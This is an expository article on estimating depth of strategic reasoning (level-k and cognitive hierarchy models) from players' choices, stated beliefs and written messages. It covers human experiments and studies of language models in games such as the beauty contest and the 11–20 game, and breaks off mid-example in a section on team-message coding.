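# Measuring depth of strategic reasoning from written reasoning and from choices

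## Levels of reasoning and two ways to measure them

Depth of strategic reasoning is the number of steps a player takes to predict what the other players in a game will do. A player who doesn't think about the others takes zero steps. A player who predicts their moves and responds to that prediction takes one, and a player who also accounts for the others making predictions takes two. Standard game theory puts no limit on the number of steps. In a Nash equilibrium, every player correctly predicts the others' moves and nobody gains by changing their own. People in experiments often depart from equilibrium, and since the mid-1990s economists have explained much of this departure by assuming that players stop after a few steps.

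Researchers now test large language models with the same kinds of games. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) gives two reasons to measure how deeply these models reason: social scientists use them to simulate human subjects, and a deeper reasoner can exploit a shallower one.

Researchers don't observe a player's steps of reasoning directly, but they can estimate depth from the player's move or, when available, from what the player wrote or said while deciding. The two estimates can differ.

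### The level-k model

Most of this research rests on the level-k model, which goes back to papers by Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson and by Rosemarie Nagel in 1994 and 1995. Level 0 is the non-strategic starting type. A level-0 player does not reason about others and might pick at random, or take whichever option stands out. A level-1 player expects everyone else to be level 0 and plays the best response, meaning the move with the highest expected payoff given that expectation. A level-2 player expects level-1 opponents and best-responds to them, and so on up. Write $a_k$ for the level-k move and $u(s, a)$ for the payoff from playing $s$ when the others play $a$. Then

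$$a_k = BR(a_{k-1}) = \arg\max_s \; u(s, a_{k-1}).$$

This recursion needs a starting move $a_0$, which the researcher has to supply. A strategic player's choice depends on the level-0 belief, which is the move that this player thinks a level-0 player would make. Actual level-0 players may move differently. If they average 60 in some game while everyone else believes they average 50, the strategic players' choices are based on 50.

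The standard example is the beauty contest, named after John Maynard Keynes's comparison of the stock market to a newspaper competition in which readers guess which faces other readers will find prettiest. In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) asked groups of 15 to 18 people in a classroom to each choose a number from 0 to 100. The person closest to $p$ times the average of all the numbers won 20 Deutschmarks (about $13), and ties split the prize. Everyone knew $p$, which is 2/3 in the best-known version.

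Suppose the level-0 belief is 50, which is both the average of random picks and the obvious middle of the range. A level-1 player expects an average of 50 and picks two thirds of it, 33.3. A level-2 player expects 33.3 and picks 22.2, and a level-3 player picks 14.8. Rounded to whole numbers, these picks are 33, 22 and 15. In general, a level-$k$ player picks $a_k = 50p^k$, where $p$ is two thirds in this example. As $k$ increases, the pick shrinks towards 0, the only Nash equilibrium, without reaching it.

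*A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004) proposed a variant in which a level-k player expects a mix of all the lower levels, in their true relative proportions, instead of level k-1 alone. A level-2 player then expects a mix of 50s and 33s. If players average 1.5 steps of reasoning, as the paper suggests, a level-2 player picks about 27, compared with 22 in the level-k model.

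This arithmetic is slightly off because a player's own number also enters the average. If the other 14 players in a group of 15 average 50, the number that exactly hits the target is 32.6, not 33.3. Nagel found no sign that her subjects tried to correct for this, and in a group of that size it hardly matters. It matters a great deal with two players, because the lower number is always closer to two thirds of their average. A player who picks 0 therefore cannot lose, and any player who reasons even one step should pick it, so the sequence 33, 22, 15 applies only to the game with many players.

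*The 11–20 Money Request Game* (Arad and Rubinstein, 2012) introduced a second game, designed to make the levels easier to identify. Each of two players requests a whole number of shekels between 11 and 20 and receives that amount. A player who requests exactly one shekel less than the other receives an extra 20 shekels. Someone who ignores the opponent will request 20, the largest sum available for certain. The best reply to 20 is 19, which pays 39. The best reply to 19 is 18, which pays 38, and the best reply to 18 is 17, which pays 37.

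| Level | Beauty contest, p = 2/3, level-0 belief 50 | 11–20 game, level-0 belief 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50 | 20 |
| 1 | 33 | 19 |
| 2 | 22 | 18 |
| 3 | 15 | 17 |

The right-hand column falls to 11 at level 9. The rules forbid a request of 10, so nobody can undercut 11, and the best reply to it is to request 20. The sequence therefore starts again at level 10. Alaoui and Penta (2017) point out in *Reasoning about Others' Reasoning* that a request of 19 fits level 11 or level 21 as well as level 1. Hardly anyone would interpret it as one of the higher levels, but ruling them out takes a judgement about people, because the game itself allows them.

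The games differ more seriously in how much the best choice depends on the starting belief. In the 11–20 game, a player who expects the opponent to choose at random should still request 19, which earns 21 on average, while requesting 20 earns a certain 20. Similarly, 18 is the best request for anyone who thinks that more than 52.5 percent of opponents will ask for 19, whatever the rest do. In the beauty contest, each expected average has its own best number. A player who expects an average of 60 should pick 40, and one who expects 50 should pick 33.

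### One number, three thoughts

Suppose a player, Ines, picks 33 in a beauty contest with p = 2/3. Her choice-based level is the level a researcher assigns her from this choice alone. The researcher assumes a level-0 belief, works out the move each level would make given that belief, and finds the level whose move matches hers. If the level-0 belief is 50, a level-1 player would pick about 33, so Ines is at level 1.

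Her text-based level is the level a researcher assigns from what she wrote or said while choosing. Here are three things she might have written before choosing 33.

| What Ines writes | Level-0 belief in the text | Text-based level | Choice-based level, assuming a start at 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "33 is my lucky number." | none | 0 | 1 |
| "People will pick all sorts of numbers, so say 50 on average. Two thirds of that is 33." | 50 | 1 | 1 |
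| "Most people will go high, around 75. Anyone who stops to think will see that and play 50. So I'll play two thirds of 50." | 75 | 2 | 1 |

The levels in the third column follow the written instructions that coders used to assign levels to subjects' messages in *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (Wang, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026). One sample text for level 0 is "My favorite number is 74", which gives a reason for a number but doesn't respond to anyone else. At level 1, the writer multiplies something by $p$ without allowing for the others doing the same. At level 2, the writer sees that the others respond too.

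The reasoning in the second text starts from 50, but in the third text Ines derives 50 from 75. Under the instructions, coders record a number as the level-0 belief only if the writer did not reach it by reasoning about levels, so 50 is not Ines's level-0 belief. A coder who skimmed the third text for the familiar "two thirds of 50" would get both the starting point and the level wrong.

Wang and colleagues had 72 students explain a suggested number to a teammate, and the coders could find a level-0 belief in 35 of the messages. Only 13 of these beliefs were exactly 50, and the full set ranged from 0 to 100, so a start at 75 is not far-fetched. Many departures from 50 don't change the choice-based level. Someone who starts at 60 and takes one step lands on 40, which is closer to 33 than to 50, so the choice-based level is correctly 1. But a start at 75 makes the choice-based level one too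 low, because 75 is one whole step above 50.

Nagel had a related worry when she chose the value of $p$. Some players may reason by elimination, starting from the top of the range. With $p = 2/3$, the target would be only 67 even if everyone said 100, so numbers above 67 make no sense; if nobody goes above 67, numbers above 44 make no sense, and so on. This produces 67, 44 and 30, while reasoning from a start at 50 produces 50, 33 and 22. With $p = 1/2$, both ways of reasoning produce 50, 25 and 12.5, so a researcher could not tell them apart from the choices. Choosing $p$ well does not help with players who pick a lucky number, though. Arad and Rubinstein warn that a researcher may credit a choice to some level of reasoning when a completely different decision rule produced it.

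Written reasoning also has a weakness as a measure, because people leave things out. Coders working for Wang and colleagues had to infer only what clearly followed from the message and leave the field blank when nothing did. If Ines reasons two steps but writes only "let's go with 33", a careful coder may well assign her no level.

Zhang and Sarkar use a shorter route from text to level. They extract from a language model's text only the move it predicts for the opponent, look up that move's level in the game's sequence, and add one. This works as long as everyone agrees where the sequence starts, and in their games the payoffs make one starting move the natural choice. The method would fail on the third text above if the researcher assumed a start at 50. The researcher would then treat the predicted move of 50 as level 0 and assign Ines to level 1.

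### What a player could do

Ines's capacity, the deepest reasoning she can carry out, may exceed the level at which she chooses to act, so neither estimate measures it. Alaoui and Penta give the example of a player who understands five steps but plays at level 3 because this player expects an opponent at level 2. This player is not making a mistake. In the beauty contest, if the others average 50, the winning number is about 33, and a player who continues to 15 wins nothing. Ines might see the whole argument down to 0 and still pick 33 because she expects the others to guess.

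For this reason, *Measuring Higher-Order Rationality with Belief Control* (Chen, Fong and Lin, 2023) treats the depth that shows in a player's choices as only a lower bound on what the player can do. Even that bound holds only if the player chose the move by reasoning. The Ines with the lucky number has a choice-based level of 1, but she may be unable to reason even one step.

A player's written reasoning sometimes shows that they can reason more deeply than their choice suggests. For example, a player might write that in theory everybody should say 0, but that nobody will, so 33 is a better choice. The coding instructions of Wang and colleagues therefore include a separate mark for players who mention the equilibrium, whether or not they play it.

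Capacity may not be fixed either. In the model in *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning* (Alaoui and Penta, 2016), players behave as if they weighed the mental effort of reasoning against what it could earn them, so the same person may understand more steps of a game when more money is at stake.

### Text from a language model

A language model playing one of these games often writes out some reasoning before answering. This text, called the model's chain of thought, is the obvious material for a text-based level. A chain of thought is faithful if it describes the considerations and steps that produced the answer. Reasoning that is correct or fits the answer well can still be unfaithful if the model reached the answer another way.

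Suppose a language model writes the second of Ines's texts and answers 33. Its text-based and choice-based levels are both 1. The model may have done what it wrote, predicting an average of 50 and computing a reply, or it may have reproduced both the number and the explanation from its training data. Economists have been publishing on the beauty contest for thirty years, so the training data very probably contain many copies of the number 33 next to the explanation "two thirds of 50". If the model drew on those copies, the two estimates would agree even though it made no prediction about the other players. A student who remembers 33 from a lecture can likewise write out the textbook argument for a teammate.

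Zhang and Sarkar built unfamiliar games partly because of this problem, since in a familiar game a language model can reach the right action without any iterated reasoning. They also state that comparing the two levels tests only whether they are consistent, not whether the written steps caused the move, and they cite experiments in which models explained answers they had already reached. Testing causation requires an intervention, such as altering the written reasoning and checking whether the answer changes.

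Disagreement between the two levels doesn't show that a text is unfaithful either. The lucky-number text and the text that starts from 75 are both scored at a level other than the choice-based 1, but both could be honest accounts of how Ines arrived at 33. In the first case, a non-strategic rule happened to produce a level-1 number. In the second, the depth scored from the text was right, and the choice-based level was wrong because the researcher assumed she started at 50.

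## Estimating a level from choices alone

A single pick of 33 in the beauty contest can come from one step of reasoning, from two steps or from a lucky number. A researcher who has only choices needs many of them from the same player, in games where the competing explanations predict different moves. Nagel's game separates explanations poorly, even for players who reason. With $p = 2/3$, a level-2 player picks two thirds of 33.3. Another player might rule out every number above 66.7, because the target can never be higher, expect the others to spread evenly over the rest, and also pick two thirds of 33.3. Both players pick 22.2, and for any $p$ below 1 they would both pick $50p^2$.

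### Sixteen guessing games

Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006), in *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games*, gave 88 subjects 16 games designed so that such players would make different guesses. In each game, two players guess a number at the same time. Each player has a lower limit of 100 or 300, an upper limit of 500 or 900, and a target of 0.5, 0.7, 1.3 or 1.5. These differ between players and change from game to game. A player earns more the closer their guess is to their own target multiplied by their partner's guess. Subjects had a new partner in each game and saw no results until the end, so they could not learn what others tend to do.

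The paper calls a rule that fixes a guess in every game a type. A level-1 player treats all guesses between the partner's limits as equally likely, and so multiplies the midpoint by the player's own target. Take a player with limits 100 and 900 and target 1.3, whose partner has limits 300 and 900 and target 0.7:

- At level 1, the player expects an average of 600 and guesses 1.3 × 600 = 780.
- At level 2, the player works out the partner's level-1 guess, 0.7 × 500 = 350, and guesses 1.3 × 350 = 455.
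- At level 3, the player expects the partner to answer 780 with 0.7 × 780 = 546, and guesses 709.8.
- A player who reasons by elimination sees that the partner has no reason to go above 0.7 × 900 = 630. The midpoint of the remaining range is 465, which leads to a guess of 604.5.
- In equilibrium, the partner guesses the lower limit of 300 and the player guesses 390.

The first column of numbers below shows this game, and the other two columns show games that separate the types less well.

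| Type | Own limits 100–900, target 1.3; partner 300–900, target 0.7 | Own limits 300–500, target 0.7; partner 100–900, target 1.5 | Own limits 300–500, target 1.5; partner 300–900, target 1.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Level 1 | 780 | 350 | 500 |
| Level 2 | 455 | 420 | 500 |
| Level 3 | 709.8 | 367.5 | 500 |
| Elimination, one round | 604.5 | 420 | 500 |
| Equilibrium | 390 | 500 | 500 |

A guess of 420 in the middle game fits both level 2 and elimination, and a guess of 500 in the right-hand game fits every type. But over the whole set, any two types differ in at least eight games, and level 2 differs from elimination in 13. The set can therefore separate the types without any single game giving each level its own move. The games that Zhang and Sarkar built for language models do give each level its own move within a single game.

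### From guesses to a type

Nearly half of the subjects can be matched to a type with almost no statistical analysis. Of the 88 subjects, 43 guessed within 0.5 of what a single type would guess in at least 7 of the 16 games, and three of them did so in all 16. Each game allowed between 200 and 800 whole-number guesses, so luck is not a plausible explanation for seven matches.

For the other 45, the researcher needs a way to weigh hits against misses. Costa-Gomes and Crawford used maximum likelihood, which asks how probable a subject's guesses would be if the subject were of a given type, and assigns the type that makes them most probable. They assumed that a subject of type $k$ makes that type's guess exactly with probability $1-\varepsilon$. Otherwise the subject guesses elsewhere between the limits, and mistakes that cost less may be more likely. If $n_k$ of the $G = 16$ guesses miss, the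 likelihood is

$$L_k = (1-\varepsilon)^{G-n_k}\;\varepsilon^{n_k}\prod_{g\,\in\,\text{misses}} d^k_g(x_g,\lambda),$$

where $d^k_g$ is the probability density of the wrong guess $x_g$ in game $g$, and $\lambda$ measures how strongly the subject avoids expensive mistakes. The best estimate of $\varepsilon$ is the share of misses, $n_k/G$.

Suppose a subject's guesses match level 2 in 11 games and level 1 in 3 and, for simplicity, that misses are spread evenly over a range of 400 numbers. Each miss then adds $\ln(1/400)$, about −6, to the log-likelihood. Level 2 has 5 misses and a total of about −40, while level 1 has 13 misses and a total of about −86, so the subject is clearly assigned to level 2. In the paper, three real subjects with 11 exact level-2 guesses have log-likelihoods between −35.3 and −40.5, close to the simplified estimate.

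Maximum likelihood always assigns a best-fitting type, even to someone who guesses at random. Costa-Gomes and Crawford could not reject a model of random guessing for 10 subjects. They also tested each subject's assigned type against the guess sequences of the other 87 subjects, treating each sequence as a rival type. If 12 or more of these sequences explained the subject's guesses better than the assigned type did, they treated the assignment as accidental. They also set aside 11 subjects who fell into small clusters, whose members resembled one another more than any type on the list.

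| Type | Clear from exact matches | Highest likelihood | Surviving the checks | Surviving, with searches included |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Level 1 | 20 | 43 | 27 | 29 |
| Level 2 | 12 | 20 | 17 | 14 |
| Level 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Elimination, one round | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Equilibrium | 8 | 14 | 11 | 10 |
| Best response to subjects' actual guesses | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Unclassified | 45 | 0 | 30 | 33 |

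The checks removed 16 of the 43 subjects whom the likelihood had placed at level 1, more than for any other type. A study that reports only the best-fitting type for everyone will therefore probably overstate how many people take one step of reasoning. The equilibrium label also needs care, because the eight subjects who looked like equilibrium players missed the equilibrium guess 44 times in games where it differs from the level-3 guess, and every miss was in the direction of level 3.

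The label "level 2" also depends on the model used. In the cognitive hierarchy model of Camerer, Ho and Chong, players who take two steps of reasoning and players who take three make the same guess in these games as a level-2 player in the level-k model, so the experiment can't distinguish between the two models.

### What the searches added

For 71 of the subjects, the limits and targets were hidden behind boxes on the screen. A subject had to click to open a box and close it before opening the next, and the software recorded the order. A level-1 player needs the partner's two limits and the player's own target. A level-2 player also needs the partner's target, because the partner's guess depends on it. Someone who never looks at the partner's target cannot be calculating a level-2 guess, even if their guess matches it.

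When Costa-Gomes and Crawford re-estimated types from guesses and searches together, 55 subjects had a reliable type, slightly fewer than the 58 from guesses alone, so the searches were more useful for checking labels than for producing new ones. One subject's guesses matched level 2 in seven games and level 1 in six. The guesses alone favoured level 2, but the searches fitted level 1 much better, so the joint estimate was level 1. Another subject made nine exact level-1 guesses but searched so unlike a level-1 player that the joint estimate was no longer level 1, and the subject ended up unclassified. Nine exact matches are strong evidence about a person's rule for choosing numbers, but leave some doubt about how the person reached them.

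### Levels that change from game to game

If a level describes a person, it should carry over to other games. Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015), in *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication*, tested this with six of the two-person guessing games and four new "undercutting" games, which subjects saw as tables of payoffs. They estimated each subject's level separately in each game.

Levels were moderately persistent within the undercutting games. Within the guessing games, there was virtually no correlation between a subject's level in one game and the same subject's level in another. A weaker requirement, that deeper reasoners stay ahead of shallower ones even if their levels change, held in the undercutting games but failed in the guessing games. Yet the overall distribution of levels looked much like those in earlier studies, so a researcher who saw only that distribution would have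 had no reason to suspect that individual subjects' levels were inconsistent.

Part of the instability may come from estimating a level from each choice separately. A person who always uses the level 2 rule but makes mistakes in half the games would appear at several levels. But levels estimated the same way in the undercutting games did persist, so this noise cannot be the whole explanation unless the guessing games produce far more of it.

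The instructions may also matter. Costa-Gomes and Crawford gave long instructions and a test in which subjects had to calculate best responses, and about 20 percent of those in the main sessions failed it or withdrew. Georganas and colleagues gave shorter instructions and no such test, and their subjects made exact level-k guesses much less often. Georganas and colleagues suspect that the longer preparation prompts people to think in best responses. The test may also have removed people who can't think that way.

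Georganas and colleagues found their strongest evidence against a level-k reading of the guessing games when they changed the payoffs of one game so that a single guess was best whatever the partner did. A player who computes best responses should switch to that guess, but very few subjects chose it, and behaviour as a whole did not change significantly. The rule these subjects followed apparently did not depend much on what the best response was. Georganas and colleagues conclude that level-k thinking is one of several rules of thumb people have, and that the setting affects which one they use. Choices alone can't show whether players' reasoning changed between games or only their inferred level did, which is one argument for collecting their messages too.

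### The level a player acts on

A player can also change levels on purpose. *Who is Strategic?*, another study of two-player guessing games, raises the possibility that people who follow a fixed rule form no beliefs about their opponents. It tests this by checking whether such players adapt when they learn something about the opponent. Georganas and colleagues had subjects play against a random opponent and against the people with the highest and lowest scores on a set of quizzes. Some subjects changed their strategy against the stronger opponent, but neither their own quiz scores nor their levels predicted who would.

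Alaoui and Penta found a more systematic pattern in the experiment that accompanies *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*. They used a version of the 11–20 game in which two players who make the same request each get 10 extra tokens. This removes the cycle in the original game, so a request of 19 can only be level 1. They divided students into groups by field of study or by test score, and told each player which group the opponent came from. Players made higher-level requests when they thought their opponents were more sophisticated and when the bonus for undercutting was larger. Changing the opponent had a larger effect when the bonus was small.

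In simple cases, their model makes the level played the lower of two numbers:

$$\text{level played} = \min(\text{capacity},\; \text{expected level of the opponent} + 1).$$

A request of 17 can therefore come from a capacity of 3 or from a belief that the opponent is at level 2.

In *Reasoning about Others' Reasoning*, Alaoui and Penta tried to tell whether players stop at a level because of what they believe about their opponents or because they can't see further steps, without asking them for explanations. They gave some players a tutorial on the logic of the game, including best responses and iterated reasoning, but no information on how people tend to play. These players then faced opponents who had not had the tutorial. Since the opponents had not changed, a player who was at level 3 only because they believed their opponents were at level 2 should stay at level 3. A player who moves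 to a higher level presumably couldn't see the further steps before the tutorial.

Testing the effect of higher stakes requires a different comparison. If Ann's bonus goes up, she may reason further herself, or she may expect Bob to anticipate that she will. Alaoui and Penta therefore matched Ann, with her higher bonus, against a choice that Bob had already made in a low-stakes game with somebody else. She has no reason to change her beliefs about Bob, so a change in her request must come from her own reasoning.

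In two experiments with 180 students in total, reasoning capacity limited a large fraction of players when the opponent seemed more sophisticated. A significant fraction also took account of the opponent's incentives to think. Some level-3 choices therefore reflect the limit of a player's reasoning capacity, but a researcher cannot tell which ones without a second treatment.

Costa-Gomes and Crawford also have evidence on capacity. They trained 148 separate subjects in particular decision rules and paid them to play against a computer whose rule they knew. A large majority could find the right guesses for any of the main types, including equilibrium. So the people who did not play equilibrium in the main sessions were probably capable of it, although training may create an ability that people would not have had on their own.

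### Asking for beliefs as numbers

A researcher can ask players what they expect the others to do, without asking them to explain their reasoning. The answers are numbers, so the researcher doesn't have to interpret text and can check directly whether a player's choice is a best response to what the player believes.

People's choices are often not best responses to their own stated beliefs. Alempaki, Colman and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating the failure to best respond in experimental games*, tried to make best-responding as easy as possible. In each of eight games with three strategies per player, 100 subjects first ranked the possible outcomes and then estimated how many of ten opponents would choose each strategy. They chose their own strategy with both answers still on the screen. The experimenters paid them for accurate beliefs as well as for the outcome of the game. Only 54 percent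 of choices were best responses to the stated beliefs, compared with the 33 percent that random choice would produce.

Some players may care about the other person's payoff, which would make the standard calculation wrong for them. When Alempaki and colleagues used each subject's own ranking of the outcomes instead of the money, the rate rose only to 57 percent. For subjects whose rankings showed a dislike of unequal payoffs, it rose from 54 to 61 percent. Subjects made fewer mistakes when mistakes cost them more, which suggests that many mistakes came from slight imprecision in choosing between options of nearly equal value. Another 94 subjects played the same games without ranking outcomes or stating beliefs, and their choices were no less sophisticated overall.

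Alempaki and colleagues list several earlier experiments, including one by Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker from 2008, in which many players also failed to best-respond to their own stated beliefs. An honest player's stated belief and move can therefore easily imply different levels. For example, someone who expects level-1 opponents may still fail to choose the level-2 move. Any comparison between a language model's predictions and its moves needs to account for how often people's moves don't match their stated beliefs.

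Beliefs are most useful when choices do not separate the levels. In *Identifying Level-k Reasoning in Repeated Games*, Gill and Rosokha (2026) studied a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which 394 subjects chose among ten complete strategies, such as always defecting or cooperating until the other side defects. A level-1 player, who thinks all ten strategies are equally likely, may choose to always defect. A level-2 player, who expects opponents to always defect, may choose the same strategy, so only their beliefs distinguish the two players.

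Gill and Rosokha count subjects as level 1 if their stated beliefs are close to uniform and their strategy is close to a best response to those beliefs. For level 2, the beliefs must be close to ones that level-1 play would justify. They measure closeness by the payoff lost relative to the ideal belief or strategy. They choose the tolerance that places the largest share of subjects in exactly one of the two levels, because hardly anyone qualifies if it is too small and the same people qualify for both levels if it is too large.

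The joint method also excludes people who make a level-1 or level-2 choice for some other reason, such as imitation or confusion. A substantial fraction of subjects still qualified. People with higher scores on a reasoning test were more likely to be at level 2, and subjects shifted from level 1 towards level 2 between the first and last repeated game. Georganas and colleagues, who estimated levels from choices without beliefs, had found that their quizzes generally did not predict levels. Better identification may partly explain the difference, though the games and tests also differed.

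### Estimates for language models

In *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Kader and Lee (2025) applied a modified version of this estimation to six language models. The models played the beauty contest, a two-person guessing game and the 11–20 game. In the basic beauty contest, Kader and Lee told each model that there were 11 players, set $p$ to 2/3, and collected 100 independent answers. They then used maximum likelihood to find the mixture of levels 0 to 4 and equilibrium play that best explained the answers.

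Three of the models were trained to reason at length before answering: OpenAI's o1-preview, Claude 4 Sonnet in its thinking mode, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. On average, they scored at least one to two levels above the three standard models, with o1-preview highest. In Kader and Lee's estimates, the reasoning models often matched or exceeded human depth across the three games, while the standard models fell below it. The split was less clear in the basic beauty contest, where the standard model Claude 3.5 Sonnet also chose at higher levels than people do and Gemini 1.5 was close to the human estimates. Newer models have since replaced all six.

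A mixture estimated this way differs from the type that Costa-Gomes and Crawford assigned to a person. They had one subject's choices in 16 different games, while Kader and Lee had one model's 100 answers to a single prompt. A split of 60 answers at level 1 and 40 at level 2 could reflect randomness in how the model produces text rather than a mix of shallow and deep reasoners within it. The split also does not show that the model would follow a single rule if the limits and targets changed.

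The distinction between capacity and the level acted on also applies here. All six models gave appropriate best responses when Kader and Lee told them what the other players would do, so differences in their picks probably don't come from trouble with the multiplication. They may reflect how many steps a model takes or how sophisticated it expects the other players to be. A deeper pick is not always better. Po Han Teo, whose experiment appears below, cites a 2025 comparison by Alekseenko and colleagues in which leading models guessed around 18 and people around 37. Against people who average 37, the winning number is about 25, so a guess of 18 is too low.

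The 11–20 game produced very different results in early 2024. Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024), in *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, ran it 1,000 times with each of eight models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and several versions of Llama. Apart from GPT-3.5, the more advanced models mostly requested 20 or 19, which are levels 0 and 1. People typically request 17, which is level 3. These scores are out of date because the models are several generations old and the experiment included none of the reasoning models that Kader and Lee tested later.

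The experiment still shows two weaknesses of the method. GPT-3.5 appeared to reason more deeply than GPT-4, but its requests were spread over the whole range. Every number in the 11–20 game belongs to some level, so a model that picked at random would receive an average level of 4.5. Alaoui and Penta warn that this feature makes the game unsuitable for testing whether players use level-k reasoning. Random picks would rarely match any type in a guessing game with hundreds of possible numbers. The levels also changed with the prompt, even though the strategic problem stayed the same. GPT-4 reasoned less deeply with instructions in Chinese than in English, and GPT-3.5 changed its requests when Gao and colleagues told it to act as a rational or a human player.

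To explain such results, Teo (2026) proposes in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* that a model recognises the kind of game and retrieves a level it associates with that kind, without working anything out from the particular rules. The experiment used Qwen 2.5 models in six sizes, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and covered 360 combinations of size, sampling randomness, numerical precision, training and wording. The retrieved level depended on the model's size.

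Much of the evidence for retrieval comes from a second game, in which four players decide over ten rounds how many tokens to put into a common pot. Each token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to every player, so a player earns more by keeping their tokens. People start by contributing about half and give less as the rounds go on. The models' contributions stayed flat or rose at every model size. The models cooperated more when the game had no fixed end, so they were somewhat sensitive to the type of game. But they didn't cut their contributions when the instructions identified the last round, although a player who reasons backwards from the end would.

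Retrieval would explain this pattern, but so would a general habit of cooperating. Contributions to a common pot also measure depth less directly than guesses in the beauty contest do. The result may also be specific to these models. Teo cites a 2026 benchmark by Affonso, covering 25 models and 38 games, in which models did stop cooperating in the last round when a game had a known end. The hypothesis is interesting, but the evidence for it is limited. Teo's paper is a working draft and covers only one family of fairly small models.

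### Remembered solutions

A model that remembers the published equilibrium of a well-known game can appear to reason even more deeply than one that repeats a textbook 33. Kader and Lee's mixture has a category for equilibrium play, which corresponds to unlimited steps of reasoning. An answer of 0 in the beauty contest would count towards that category even if the model had only remembered it.

Gao and colleagues looked for signs of this by asking their models to reproduce the instructions of various games. The models generally recalled the instructions of classic games that measure depth of reasoning perfectly, but could not reproduce those of the 11–20 game. Other researchers had found that language models matched or exceeded human depth in the beauty contest, but Gao and colleagues' models fell below it in the less familiar 11–20 game. Gao and colleagues suggest that memory may account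 for some of the earlier successes.

The comparison is suggestive, but familiarity is not the only difference between the two games. A player who undercuts in the 11–20 game gives up a guaranteed 20 shekels, while the beauty contest has no such safe option. People's levels also don't carry over from one game to another. And a model might have learned from discussions of the 11–20 game even if it can't recite the instructions.

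Changing the rules of a familiar game makes a better test if the change makes the remembered answer wrong. Gao and colleagues tried two variants of the 11–20 game. In one, a request of 20 also earned the bonus if the opponent requested 11. In the other, undercutting cost the same for every request from 11 to 19. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did not change their answers in either variant. But in both, the best reply to 20 is still 19 and the best reply to 19 is still 18, so a model that understood the game perfectly would have had little reason to change. Kader and Lee varied $p$ in the beauty contest, but Nagel's original experiments already used 1/2, 2/3 and 4/3, so the answers for those values are also in the literature.

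If the bonus in the 11–20 game falls from 20 shekels to half a shekel, a request of 19 pays at most 19.5, so 20 is the best request whatever the opponent does. A model that still requests 18, and writes that it is undercutting an opponent who will undercut 20, has reproduced the argument for the original game. A researcher using the usual scale would assign it level 2 from both the choice and the text.

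Failing such a test shows that the model's move was not a best response to the game as the researcher presented it. It does not prove that the model remembered the answer, because a rule of thumb can produce the same result as easily as memory can. The subjects studied by Georganas and colleagues had no famous solution to recall, and they too played much as before when the payoffs changed and one guess became best against every partner.

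## Team messages in the beauty contest

Researchers can ask players how they chose their numbers, but players who earn nothing by explaining have little reason to do it carefully. In *Out of your mind*, Burchardi and Penczynski (2014) gave players a financial reason to explain by giving each a teammate to convince. Their intra-team communication method works as follows in the beauty contest.

1. The computer pairs players at random and anonymously. Each pair forms a team and splits its earnings equally.
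2. Each player enters a suggested number and writes one message to the teammate, of any length. Neither has seen anything from the other yet.
3. The computer delivers both suggestions and both messages at the same time.
4. Each player enters a final number.
5. The computer picks one of the two final numbers, each with probability one half, and enters it in the contest against the other teams' numbers.

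Suppose Ines is sure that 22 will win, while her teammate plans to enter 60. In the original experiment the winning team received £20, so each member got £10. If the teammate sticks to 60, the team wins only when the computer picks Ines's number, so she can expect £5. If she persuades the teammate to enter 22, she can expect £10. She also gains nothing by misleading her teammate, because they share their earnings, whereas she might gain if they were competing.

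A player can send only one message, so she can't answer questions or supply a missing step later, and her argument has to be complete. A bare "22" would look arbitrary to someone who had settled on 60. Penczynski (2015), in *Persuasion*, reanalysed the data from the original experiment and found that 10 of the 14 players who received a message of fewer than 40 characters kept their own number.

Both players write before they read, so the message and the suggested number reflect only the writer's own thinking. Researchers therefore assign levels from these rather than from the final number, which players choose after reading their partner's message. Players first answer two unpaid practice questions about the year of a historical event, which teach them how to use the messages without training them in strategic reasoning.

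### Why not let teammates talk?

Economists had already studied conversations between teammates. Cooper and Kagel (2005), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One?*, compared individuals with two-person teams in signalling games, in which a player's move can reveal something the opponent doesn't know. A monopolist with either high or low costs chooses one of seven output levels. A potential competitor sees the output but not the costs, and profits from entering the market only if the costs are high. A high-cost monopolist who ignores the competitor chooses output 2. In one version, a high-cost monopolist who considers what the competitor will infer chooses 3, 4 or 5 to pass for a low-cost firm.

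The choice of 2 alone doesn't show whether a team expected the competitor to stay out anyway or hadn't thought about the competitor's reaction at all. The conversations supported the second explanation. One team settled on 2 because "It's the highest for both", meaning that it paid best whether or not the competitor entered, and never discussed how its output might affect the competitor's decision to enter. Cooper and Kagel coded such exchanges as myopic, the second most common category before high-cost teams first tried to play strategically. The critical step was to reason from the competitor's point of view. Statements of such reasoning were among the best predictors of whether a team would continue to play strategically after its first attempt.

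Teams learned to play strategically faster than individuals did. In two of the three versions of the game, they matched or beat a benchmark called "truth wins", under which a pair finds the solution whenever at least one of its members would have found it alone. If 30 percent of individuals would find it, the benchmark for pairs is 51 percent, since $1 - 0.7^2 = 0.51$. Teams that beat this benchmark must have gained something from the conversation. A researcher therefore can't use a transcript of a free conversation to determine how deeply either member would have reasoned alone, which is what a level is supposed to measure. Burchardi and Penczynski's method doesn't include a free conversation, so researchers can attribute each argument to one person.

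### From a message to two bounds

Two coders who know the level-k model read the messages independently, in two stages, and meet after each stage to settle disagreements. In the first stage they see only the message. They record a lower bound, which is the lowest level consistent with the message, and the level-0 belief if the message reveals one. In the second stage they also see the suggested number and record an upper bound, which is the highest level consistent with both the message and the number. The coders are told to be cautious in the first stage and generous in the second. Wang and colleagues, who repeated the experiment in 2026, explain that the coders don't see the number at first because it could bias the lower bound. For example, a coder who knew that a player had suggested 22 might find two steps of reasoning in a vague message.

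Suppose Ines writes this message, with $p = 2/3$:

"People will say about 50 on average, so the target should be around 33. I'd go a bit lower than that to be safe."

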